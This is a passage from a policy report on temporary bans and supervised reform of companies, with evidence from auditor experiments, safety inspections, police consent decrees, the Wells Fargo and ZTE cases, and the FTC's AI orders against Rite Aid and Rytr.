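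Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, they randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

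The colleges also re-measured some plants in the unchanged group, without telling the auditors that this could happen. In 29 per cent of these cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true one was above it. Under the new system the rate was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new system. So the difference came from how auditors were hired, paid and checked, and not from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

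Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to make a mid-ranked plant cleaner than about another 8 per cent of plants if pollution followed a bell curve. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Better information changed behaviour here because a regulator was ready to act on it. The researchers took the final measurements about six months after the last audit visit, too soon to tell whether the plants would keep their emissions down.

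Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which changes mattered. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings auditors work even when someone re-checks a few readings. If nobody re-checks, a plant can secretly pay the auditor.

This experiment is the best evidence on whether a company should choose and pay the person who certifies its reform. Most of the remedies described so far fall somewhere between the two systems it compared. US health care companies choose their own billing reviewers, subject to a veto, and companies with a corporate monitor nominate the candidates. In the nursing home agreements, the government chose the monitor but the company still paid. The experiment suggests that letting companies choose reviewers or nominate monitors is risky, but it did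 not test a veto or a government-approved shortlist.

Unlike a large technology company, the factories were small or medium-sized, and dozens of audit firms could serve them, whereas only a few organisations may be able to examine an advanced AI system. Pollution also has a legal limit and is measured with a standard instrument, so a second team can repeat a reading. An outsider can also measure a facial recognition system's rate of false matches again on the same images, but it is much harder to repeat a check of whether a developer's safety staff can stop a release.

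### Random inspections

Inspections matter most after a ban ends, when a company may be tempted to let its compliance programme decay. California's workplace safety inspectors chose some firms in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9 per cent and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent, with no detectable change in sales, employment or firm survival.

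A Department of Labor review under the same title rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors had drawn the firms, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and size, but the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that kept records of its lottery. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, describes 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes. Workplaces picked by the lottery had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance. This understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter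 of the others within three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. Their estimate is probably higher because it accounts for the visits to workplaces the lottery did not pick.

An inspection in the federal programme cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 for each serious injury prevented. On the more cautious estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the cost was $4,250 per injury. These figures exclude employers' costs, but they are still far below the tens of millions of dollars that a corporate monitor appears to cost for each recorded violation it prevents. Johnson and his colleagues estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would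 prevent the most.

The gains from a single inspection seem to last for years, while those from a monitor may fade once the monitor leaves. One possible reason is that a guard fitted to a machine stays there, while a habit of reporting problems needs constant attention. Much of what makes an AI company safe or unsafe is more like that habit. Injuries also happen often enough for insurers and agencies to count them, so even small effects show up in the data. If an AI developer caused one catastrophic failure in ten years, researchers would have too little data to detect such effects.

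### Penalties that rise with each offence

The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat air polluters more heavily than first offenders and can label them "high priority violators". In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of this approach using a model in which each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment. They fitted the model to enforcement data and calculated what would happen if past offences no longer counted. Figueiredo's *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?* gives their sample as 107,705 plants.

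Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage constant, the agency would have to raise fines by 519 per cent.

Escalating fines can have a large effect because most of the pressure comes from later fines that the agency never has to collect. Suppose a plant looks four years ahead and can fix its equipment for 50. A flat yearly fine must exceed 12.5 to make the repair worthwhile, and a plant that breaks the rules once by accident pays that fine too. If the fine is instead 2 in the first year and 20 in each later year, continued pollution costs 62, so the plant makes the repair. A plant with one accidental lapse pays only 2.

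The result supports Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of penalties, and suggests that a company that reoffends after a ban should face a faster and heavier response than a first offender. But Blundell and his colleagues did not observe plants under a system without escalation, so their figures depend on how well their model describes the plants' decisions. Escalation also needs repeated offences that inspectors can detect. Air polluters commit many of these, but a developer of advanced AI might cause one very serious harm with few warnings before it. Regulators could escalate earlier if they also penalised smaller lapses, such as a missed safety test.

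### Police departments under court supervision

American police departments offer the closest match to supervised reform with a test for release. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue departments that habitually violate people's rights, and most settle. Under a consent decree, a judge enforces the agreed reforms and usually appoints a team of monitors. Walker (2022), in *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, counts 69 investigations and 40 settlements, 20 of them consent decrees. Supervision typically ends once a department has met 95 per cent of the terms for two years.

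Goh (2020) compared more than 900 police departments from 2000 to 2016, 36 of which had some federal intervention. Where a court appointed monitors, killings by police fell by 29 per cent. Decrees without monitors made no significant difference. After letters that recommended changes but did not require them, killings rose by 85 per cent. The letters may not have caused the rise, since the government sent them to departments that were already in trouble, and each group was small. Walker points to Miami and Cleveland, which received such letters under George W. Bush. A later administration found serious abuse in both and imposed binding decrees.

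Scrutiny can change behaviour before anyone orders a reform. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, studied Seattle during a federal investigation in 2011. Officers initiated 24 per cent fewer stops, mostly because they made fewer traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity. Serious crime did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 to 3 per cent. Stops rebounded after the investigation closed but stayed below their earlier level in minority neighbourhoods. Campbell had no data on complaints against officers, so he could not test whether misconduct fell.

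Devi and Fryer, in *Policing the Police*, found that investigations of police departments reduced homicides and total crime on average, but that both rose sharply when the investigation followed a widely shared incident of deadly force. An organisation under heavy public attack may cut back on useful work along with harmful work. The fall in patents at companies with monitors could be a similar reaction.

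The main evidence on whether reform lasts is Chanin's *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (2015). Only three of the 11 police departments that had satisfied their terms would or could share their data.

Pittsburgh's police consent decree ran from 1997 to 2002. A study about a year later found the main reforms intact. But complaints against officers rose from an average of 556 a year during the decree to 822 a year over the six years after it. The police chief who had championed the reforms left in January 2006. From then until 2012, officers used force about 1,427 times a year, up from 1,033 in the three years before, and the department disciplined officers less often.

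Cincinnati did much better. Federal supervision ended in 2007, and by 2012 officers were using force 46 per cent less often than in 2002, although crime had barely changed. Complaints also fell, even though the city had made it easier to complain. Cincinnati's reforms went further than the other cities' because a separate settlement with community groups required new approaches to crime and to relations with the public. But Walker reports that by 2018 the city's leaders had abandoned their commitment to that settlement.

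Washington's results are harder to interpret. Complaints rose by about 15 per cent a year under supervision, and from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009, the first full year after it ended. Easier reporting may explain part of the rise, and the city paid out less in lawsuits over the use of force. A review eight years after supervision ended found that excessive force had not returned, but that investigations were weaker and reporting rules looser.

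Chanin draws no causal conclusions, and three cities are too few to support any. But the Pittsburgh case suggests that a year is too soon to declare a reform successful, and that reforms can depend on one leader. This may matter for companies too, because owners can replace a chief executive as quickly as a mayor can replace a police chief.

The threat behind a decree also depends on politics. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped investigations in Phoenix, Memphis and Oklahoma City and agreements in Louisville and Minneapolis, according to NU Political Review's *When Oversight Ends* (2025). Critics doubt that decrees work at all. *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, found little or no measurable effect in that city by 2023. PORAC, a police officers' association, objects in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) that no comprehensive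 evaluation shows decrees consistently bring results. Its members have an interest in less supervision, but Walker, who favours the decrees, also found no comprehensive study.

The main difference between a police department and a technology company is that nobody can ban a police department from policing. The decrees therefore provide evidence about supervision and release, but not about the loss of a market. Police chiefs also have less control over their staff than company managers do. Walker cites a survey in which arbitrators reinstated 46 per cent of the dismissed officers who appealed. But outsiders can learn about police misconduct from complaints and lawsuits, while much of what happens inside an AI developer leaves no public trace.

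### What deters companies in general

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, looked for every study that measured how laws, inspections or punishment affect offending by companies or their staff, and found 265. They averaged the results separately by type of measure and study design. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards less crime, but only four were statistically significant.

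Punishment alone had no consistent effect. Inspections and other regulatory measures gave contradictory results for companies. Eight studies that compared groups found a large benefit, but 18 that measured correlations found a slight, insignificant harm. Combinations of measures reduced offending, but the average correlation for companies was 0.11, so they accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences in offending. Effects also tended to be larger in studies with weaker designs.

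Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed 58 studies in *What Works?* and reached similar results. They recommend a mixture of interventions, with regular inspections that also teach companies how to comply. That advice fits a remedy that combines lost business, conditions and later checks, but their categories do not isolate bans, so the review cannot show what a ban adds.

The review by Simpson and her colleagues also leaves out compliance training. They first gathered studies of ethics training and in-house compliance programmes, but then limited the review to legal measures. None of the experiments on audits and inspections isolated the effect of training either, although it is a standard condition of integrity agreements and police decrees. Few companies enter integrity agreements each year, so an experiment that randomly assigned training among them would take a long time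 to produce a result. A large company under supervision could run a quicker test by training randomly chosen offices first and comparing their error rates with those of the offices still waiting.

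## Case histories of companies let back in

No experiment has tracked a large company through a ban and its return, but documents from two well-known cases give more detail. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stopped the bank Wells Fargo from growing for more than seven years, and congressional investigators obtained emails its leaders wrote in the first year. The US government cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts in April 2018 and let it back that summer. Wells Fargo had to satisfy the Federal Reserve that it had changed, while ZTE got back in by paying and agreeing to change under supervision.

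### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo rewarded its staff for selling more products to existing customers, and thousands of employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that there were about 3.5 million such accounts. In September 2016, two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney fined it $185 million. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee, gives the most detailed history of the next few years. The committee did not formally adopt it, but the report reproduces many of the bank's emails and the regulators' letters.

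The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, knew about the bank's sales practices from 2009, and the Federal Reserve wrote private letters about the bank's weak risk management from 2013 to 2017. Neither regulator got the bank to fix the problems.

On 2 February 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank had about $2 trillion in assets, and the Fed had never before capped a financial institution's total assets (CNN Money, *The Fed Drops The Hammer On Wells Fargo*). The bank could still take deposits and make loans. It also agreed to replace four directors, and every director had to sign the order.

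The cap had no end date. To have it lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for improving board oversight and risk control, get the Fed's approval, carry them out and then pass an outside review. The review had to satisfy both the regional Reserve Bank and the Fed's director of supervision, according to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*. In December 2018 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said its governors would also vote on whether to lift the cap.

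Executives told investors they expected to finish within the year. The Fed rejected the bank's first plans in May 2018 as "materially incomplete" and rejected a revised version in March 2019, citing errors and "illogical timeframes". Fed staff had met with the bank every week to explain what they wanted, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the failures. In January 2019, Fed staff wrote that the bank's leaders still seemed to see lifting the cap by the end of the year as the main goal and to be planning the repairs around it.

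The emails support that view. In June 2018 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, proposed asking the Fed for more time, even though staff thought they could meet the deadline. He argued that a delay would let a newly hired chief risk officer read the plans before the bank submitted them, which would "reduce the chance she will recommend any fundamental changes". He also argued that it would let the Fed see more of the new system in operation, making approval more likely, and would ease tension and reinforce the impression that the bank cared most about getting the work right. Two directors replied that his logic was sound. In its official request, the bank said only that it needed time to develop a robust response.

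The bank was doing real compliance work, but its leaders were also managing what the reviewer would see, and the work suffered. One executive told Fed staff in September 2018 that the company was busy building risk programmes instead of managing the risks it already had. In April 2019 the new chief risk officer warned colleagues that she had heard "corners are being cut" on a key requirement.

The 2016 orders required an independent consultant to examine the bank's sales practices, and the bank chose the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The bank then withheld board minutes and some of Sloan's emails from the firm, citing legal privilege. Regulators later heard that Grant Thornton had told the board the withheld documents did not matter. A representative of the firm denied this, saying the firm could not judge documents it had not seen.

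Wells Fargo's board paid its chief executive, Tim Sloan, $18.4 million for 2018, including a $2 million bonus, although the Fed had capped the bank's assets that year and other federal agencies had fined it $3 billion. Arlen and Kahan worried that a penalty could hurt a company more than the person running it. Sloan resigned in late March 2019, about two weeks after the OCC publicly criticised the bank's progress.

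His successor, Charlie Scharf, came from outside the bank and never predicted when the asset cap would end. Scharf's team submitted new plans in 2020, and the bank gave the Fed the outside review in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). The Fed also made its own assessment, and lifted the cap on 30 May 2025 in its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*, but kept the rest of the 2018 order in force.

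The Fed released the bank in two steps. It lifted the cap once the bank had put the improvements in place and the first outside review of them was complete, so the bank could grow again while still under supervision. The order remained in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the bank had met the remaining conditions, which included a second outside review and a demonstration that the improved programme was effective.

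### What the cap cost and what changed

By one measure that InvestmentNews cites, the cap cost Wells Fargo about $39 billion in profit, or roughly $5.3 billion a year. Scharf said the bank was spending $2 billion a year on risk and control, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs*. On those figures, getting the cap lifted was well worth the cost of the reforms.

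The cost started small and grew. Over the period of the cap, Bank of America and Citigroup each increased their assets by 44 per cent, or about 5.1 per cent a year. If Wells Fargo would have grown at the same rate from $2 trillion, the cap held back this much after one year and after seven:

2 × 0.051 ≈ $0.10 trillion

2 × (1.051⁷ − 1) ≈ $0.83 trillion

So the pressure on the bank was about eight times greater in the seventh year than in the first. That may help explain why the bank's early plans were so poor, although investors looked ahead and marked the shares down from the start. The gradual increase also made the penalty easier to keep in place, because customers could keep using their accounts while the bank's owners lost more every year.

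It is harder to tell whether the bank's conduct improved. In a letter to the Fed, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee listed cases from the cap years, including a $35 million fine for not acting in the best interest of investment clients and a $385 million insurance settlement in 2019. The settlement probably concerned car insurance the bank had forced on borrowers until 2016, so it is poor evidence about conduct under the cap.

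By March 2026 Wells Fargo had no public consent orders (regulators' orders that a company accepts) for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). *HUD probes Wells Fargo over ‘racialized’ lending* (Saulsbery, 2026) reports that seven months later the US housing department opened an inquiry into the bank's programmes to increase Black home ownership, which date from 2017 and 2022. The inquiry probably reflects a change in government policy more than a return to old habits, but a count of new cases against the bank would still include it.

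The cap may not have caused the improvement. Wells Fargo also got a new chief executive, Charles Scharf, and new directors, and it faced several other consent orders and more than $5 billion in penalties, settlements and redress. The cap may have contributed to the change of leadership, but there is no way to know from this case what Scharf would have done without it.

### ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export American goods to Iran illegally, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. The sentence included three years' probation with an independent monitor, according to the Justice Department. ZTE also settled 380 export violations with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which suspended a ban on dealing in American exports on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement.

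ZTE had told the bureau that it had disciplined the employees involved, but in March 2018 it admitted that two letters about 39 of them contained false statements. It had paid bonuses to employees it was supposed to punish, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). On 15 April the bureau activated the ban.

The ban stopped American companies from supplying ZTE with even off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). ZTE halted its main operations within about a month. On 13 May President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, wrote that too many Chinese jobs were at risk and he had instructed the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. Thompson Hine noted that he did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials.

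The deal came less than four weeks later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, ZTE had to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the terms. It had to replace both its boards and dismiss everyone at or above senior vice president within 30 days. The bureau also issued a new ten-year ban but suspended it, and could activate it if ZTE broke any condition.

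The terms of supervision were strict. The bureau chose a special compliance coordinator to serve for the full ten years, with at least six staff, all at ZTE's expense. ZTE may not hire the coordinator until five years after the order ends. It also gave up the right to withhold compliance records from the coordinator on grounds of legal privilege. A similar waiver would have prevented Wells Fargo's dispute with Grant Thornton. However, ZTE can still withhold documents from the bureau if they count as Chinese state secrets.

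But the agreement required the bureau to lift the ban once ZTE had paid the $1 billion and met the escrow terms. Thompson Hine (2018) listed the new leadership and the coordinator among the steps ZTE had to complete first, but even on that reading, ZTE did not have to prove that its controls worked. It had six months after the order to put a full compliance programme in place, and it was back in business before that deadline. The company therefore returned first and had to reform afterwards to avoid another ban.

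The ban gave ZTE an urgent reason to settle and, while it lasted, stopped the company from obtaining American goods lawfully. But it ended before the bureau had time to see whether ZTE, which had just lied about its reforms, was now telling the truth.

### After ZTE's return

Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) cited two unnamed sources who said the Justice Department was investigating ZTE for bribing foreign officials, mainly in South America. The latest suspected act was in 2018. One source said the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement. ZTE did not comment, but in 2024 it had told staff and shareholders that it did not tolerate bribery.

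Even if the allegations are true, they do not show whether the remedy failed. Misconduct in 2018 could have happened before the new boards and the coordinator were in place. And because the coordinator's job is to check compliance with US export law, even an honest and careful one might never come across a bribe in Venezuela. But the corruption risk was known well before the 2018 agreement. In 2015, the ethics council of Norway's government pension fund linked ZTE to corruption allegations in 18 countries and recommended excluding the company from the fund. The agreement dealt with the offence that had triggered the ban and largely left out corruption.

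Under the reported resolution, ZTE would pay between $1 billion and $2 billion or more, though officials could still reinstate the ban if talks failed. That would be a heavy payment for a company that earned $1.16 billion in 2024. It would also mean that the ten-year ban had served mostly as a bargaining tool.

### Comparing the two restrictions

| | Wells Fargo | ZTE |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Limit on total assets | Ban on receiving American goods, software and technology |
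| Length | More than seven years | A few months |
| Cost to the company | About $39 billion in lost profit, by one measure | Main operations halted, then $1 billion paid and $400 million in escrow |
| What release depended on | Approved plans, put into practice and checked by outsiders and the Fed | Payment, with new leaders and reforms due on fixed dates |
| Supervisor's knowledge | Bank examiners who met the company weekly | Export control officials, later with a full-time coordinator |
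| Political or economic pressure | The Fed loosened the cap for pandemic lending | The president ordered officials to find a way back |

The bigger difference between the two cases was how long the regulator could sustain the restriction, not how skilled the regulator was. Bank examiners understood Wells Fargo's weaknesses for years before the cap but could not make its managers act. The Commerce Department understood its own export rules, and its agreement gave the coordinator wider access than Grant Thornton got at Wells Fargo.

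### Companies too important to ban

The Federal Reserve also faced pressure over Wells Fargo in April 2020, when the government wanted large banks to lend to small businesses hit by the pandemic and the cap restricted that lending. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* let Wells Fargo exclude two kinds of emergency loan from the cap. In return, the bank had to give the processing fees on one kind, and an agreed share of the benefit from the other, to the Treasury or to a non-profit that supported small businesses. The exception met the public need without rewarding the bank, and the cap still applied to everything else.

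An exception of that kind would not have been enough for ZTE, because the ban covered nearly everything the company needed from the United States. Its main operations stopped, so officials had to choose between letting the company fail and letting it back in. The shutdown also hurt ZTE's workers and American suppliers such as the chipmaker Qualcomm, which gave the Chinese and American governments a reason to want the ban lifted. The case adds to Ayres and Braithwaite's doubts about drastic penalties, because even when a regulator uses one, politicians may soon reverse it.

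It also matters who decides whether to lift a restriction. Lifting the cap required a recommendation from the supervisors and a decision by the Fed's governors. Other regulators were easier to approach. In May 2019 Wells Fargo's interim chief executive told a director that a departing political appointee at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had assured him of continued "political" oversight of the bureau's dealings with the bank. The bureau's regional director, who supervised Wells Fargo, took no part in those conversations. The conversations concerned a different order, and there is no sign that they shortened the cap.

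A cap on growth suits a company whose customers would suffer if it closed, but it penalises the owners without stopping the activity that did the harm. Wells Fargo could in principle have kept opening unauthorised accounts under the cap, as long as its total assets did not rise. The cap put pressure on the bank to reform, but in the meantime customers depended on examiners and the other orders for protection.

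### What two famous cases can show

The cases are good evidence of how the remedy can work or fail. The Wells Fargo emails show that executives may treat conditions as an obstacle to get past, and that a reviewer who keeps refusing can outlast them. No statistical study of violations could show this, because the evidence is what managers wrote to one another when they did not expect outsiders to read it. The ZTE case shows that a company can lie about its reforms while under court supervision, and that a president can end a ban before anyone has checked whether it worked.

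The Wells Fargo and ZTE cases are not enough to establish how often companies reform or fail to. If Wells Fargo counts as a success and ZTE as a failure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1 to 99 per cent, even if the two were a random sample of all such cases. They are not, because they are famous for their extreme penalties, and the companies' size brought them attention from investigators, journalists and politicians that a smaller company would escape. A regional official at the consumer bureau told congressional staff that Wells Fargo's repeated unacceptable plans were "unusual" compared with other banks, so it may be a poor guide to what usually happens even among banks.

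Anyone counting the outcomes would also have to decide how long to follow each company. ZTE appeared to have accepted reform in 2018, but the bribery investigation became serious news seven years later. The Fed did not end its order against Wells Fargo until March 2026.

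## Orders against companies that misused AI

Regulators eventually lifted their restrictions on Wells Fargo and ZTE, which made it possible to examine how the companies behaved afterwards. The two AI orders closest to a temporary ban with compliance conditions have produced no such evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, but the company closed all its stores 19 months into the ban. The FTC also banned the software company Rytr from offering a review-writing service for 20 years, then cancelled the ban after a year because the agency's new leaders thought it had no legal basis.

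### What Rite Aid did

Rite Aid began using facial recognition in 2012 to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. Two contractors helped it build a database of "persons of interest" with tens of thousands of images, many of them poor and taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a shopper with someone Rite Aid had added after an incident thousands of miles away, and it flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees who trusted the alerts followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

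The FTC's complaint concerned Rite Aid's lack of safeguards around the technology. Rite Aid had not asked either vendor how accurate the system was, and it did not track false matches after the launch. It later switched to a system that let employees report a "bad match", but did not make sure that they did so. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian than in stores in areas where it was white.

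Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but it disputed them in public. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, the company said it had piloted facial recognition in a limited number of stores and ended the programme more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. The FTC said Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores, but agreed that it stopped in 2020.

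Rite Aid was already under an FTC order at the time. The order, issued in 2010 after a case about customer and employee records allegedly left in unsecured dumpsters, required outside audits of the company's data security every two years for 20 years, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had broken that order by making many of its security checks on contractors orally and keeping no records of them, even for contractors it considered high-risk. If the allegation is right, years of required audits were not enough to make the company comply.

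### The conditions for using facial recognition again

The ban took effect in March 2024. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it covered any system that analyses faces for security or surveillance in Rite Aid's stores or on its websites, including systems that contractors ran. It exempted systems that identify employees at work and systems used only for medical care, as long as the people concerned consent.

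Rite Aid had stopped using the technology in 2020, so the ban probably did it very little harm and gave it little reason to reform. Biometric Update pointed out that Rite Aid's managers would miss at least one generation of the technology, but could learn from other retailers' mistakes in the meantime. It expected some of the conditions to be out of date by the time they mattered.

The FTC did anticipate that Rite Aid might get round the ban by switching to other biometric surveillance, such as software that recognises people by their voice or the way they walk. The order allowed this only if Rite Aid first set up the same monitoring programme it would need for facial recognition after the ban.

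Under that programme, Rite Aid had to test each system before launch and every year afterwards, in conditions like those in its stores, and check whether errors affected some groups of shoppers more than others. It had to review the database every month and remove any image linked to two or more false results. It also had to tell people when it added them to the database, unless doing so was unsafe, and answer complaints in writing. Apart from the five-year ban, the terms were to last 20 years, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Cracks Down on Rite Aid’s Deployment of AI-Based Technology* (2024).

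Rite Aid could not use a system at all without scientific evidence that its results were "likely to be accurate". The FTC gave no figure, and the outcome could depend on how the company measured accuracy. Suppose a million people enter the stores and 1,000 of them are in the database. The system recognises 900 of those 1,000, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others:

999,000 × 0.001 = 999 false alerts

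The system is right about 99.9 per cent of visitors, but more than half of its 1,899 alerts identify the wrong person. Under the order, a missed match is an error, which suggests that the company could have counted each correct decision not to flag someone as a success, in which case this system would pass.

Another rule might have stopped it: Rite Aid could not use a system if it had reason to believe that errors risked substantial harm to shoppers, and if changes to the programme did not promptly remove the risk. But Rite Aid would have applied both rules itself. It did not need an official's approval to return, whereas Wells Fargo needed the Federal Reserve's.

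The order required an outside assessor, approved by an FTC official, but the assessor's job was limited to information security. The FTC seems to have learned from the failure of the 2010 order in setting the assessor's rules. The assessor could not rely mainly on what managers said, had to record the hours each team member worked, and could not withhold documents from the FTC on grounds of confidentiality or legal privilege. But Rite Aid could withhold privileged material from the assessor, as Wells Fargo had done with Grant Thornton.

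Outside checks on Rite Aid's facial recognition would have depended on the FTC's own staff, who could demand sworn reports and records within 14 days, interview willing employees and pose as customers. Rite Aid had to record whether each alert was wrong and what employees did in response, so staff could have checked whether error rates rose over the years. They could not have used those records to tell whether the company had improved since 2020, because by the FTC's account Rite Aid had never measured its false matches before the ban.

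### What became of Rite Aid

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the FTC announced the settlement. It emerged as a private company in September 2024 and filed again in May 2025, according to a timeline in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). By then it had about 1,245 stores left. Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy* attributes the failure to debt, weak sales, strong competition and hundreds of opioid lawsuits, and does not mention the facial recognition ban. The company announced on 3 October 2025 that all its stores had closed, according to Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025).

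The ban was due to end in March 2029, so Rite Aid was never allowed to use facial recognition again.

The rival chain CVS now runs 63 former Rite Aid stores and took over the prescription files of 626 pharmacies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The FTC's order also binds Rite Aid's successors, but buying some of a bankrupt company's stores does not necessarily make the buyer a successor. Regulators that want conditions to survive a sale would do better to attach them to the stores and systems as well as to the company.

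### Deleting the models

The order also gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy the photos and videos it had used for facial recognition, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid had to tell other companies that had received the material to delete it, and had to send their replies to the FTC. *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* (Winters, 2024) argues that a business should not keep profiting from models it built or improved with illegally obtained data.

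The FTC had used this remedy before. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a company whose app stored people's photos, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on them. It also ordered the data broker X-Mode to destroy the location data it had collected and any products made from it, unless it got people's consent or made the data anonymous, whereas Rite Aid had to start again.

Deletion takes effect quickly, whether or not managers have changed their views. But a company can later build a new model from legally obtained data and may use it just as carelessly. Rite Aid had already stopped using its system, so deletion mainly made it more expensive to start again.

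Deletion is also hard to check from outside, because a copy of a model is easy to hide. The FTC required a sworn statement from Rite Aid rather than a technical inspection. Anyone who signs a false statement faces legal risk, but someone would still have to discover the copy. The deletion requirement covered only models derived from Rite Aid's images, so a vendor could keep software it had trained on other pictures.

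### Rytr's ban and its reversal

Rytr sells a service that uses generative AI to write text, including customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving its customers the means to deceive people. The FTC alleged that the software often added specific details to reviews that were unrelated to what the user had typed, and that subscribers could generate unlimited reviews, with some producing hundreds or even thousands. Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC barred it from selling any review-writing service for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy. Rytr could not regain the right to sell the service by improving its safeguards.

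Two commissioners had opposed the Rytr case, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became the FTC's chairman. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the agency to review its past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order, with the company's consent. The agency rarely reopens a settlement unless the company asks it to, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026).

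The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argued that the original complaint had not described a violation. Under the cases it cited, a supplier can be liable if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that its customers will use the product to deceive. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself wrote misleading advertising or that any of the mass-produced reviews had been published, and it acknowledged that the service could help an honest customer draft a review. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils or printers.

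The lack of evidence that anyone published a fake review is a serious weakness in the original case. The comparison with pencils is less persuasive, because a pencil maker has no records of what its customers write, while Rytr's records showed that some customers generated thousands of reviews. A narrower order might have addressed both points by limiting the number of reviews per customer and requiring customers to supply the facts. But if Rytr did not violate the law, the FTC had no grounds for a narrower order either.

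The reversal also affects other companies, since one that expects the next administration to cancel its order has less reason to spend money on compliance. Rytr got its service back without having to show that its conduct had changed, much as ZTE returned before anyone had tested its reforms. The Action Plan's review covered more than a dozen final orders, decrees and injunctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025).

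Few orders seem to have been cancelled so far. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a law firm's review from August 2026, describes only one cancellation, Rytr's. The reasoning behind that reversal would be harder to apply to a case like Rite Aid's, because the FTC alleged that employees had actually searched, expelled and accused innocent shoppers.

### What the FTC orders now

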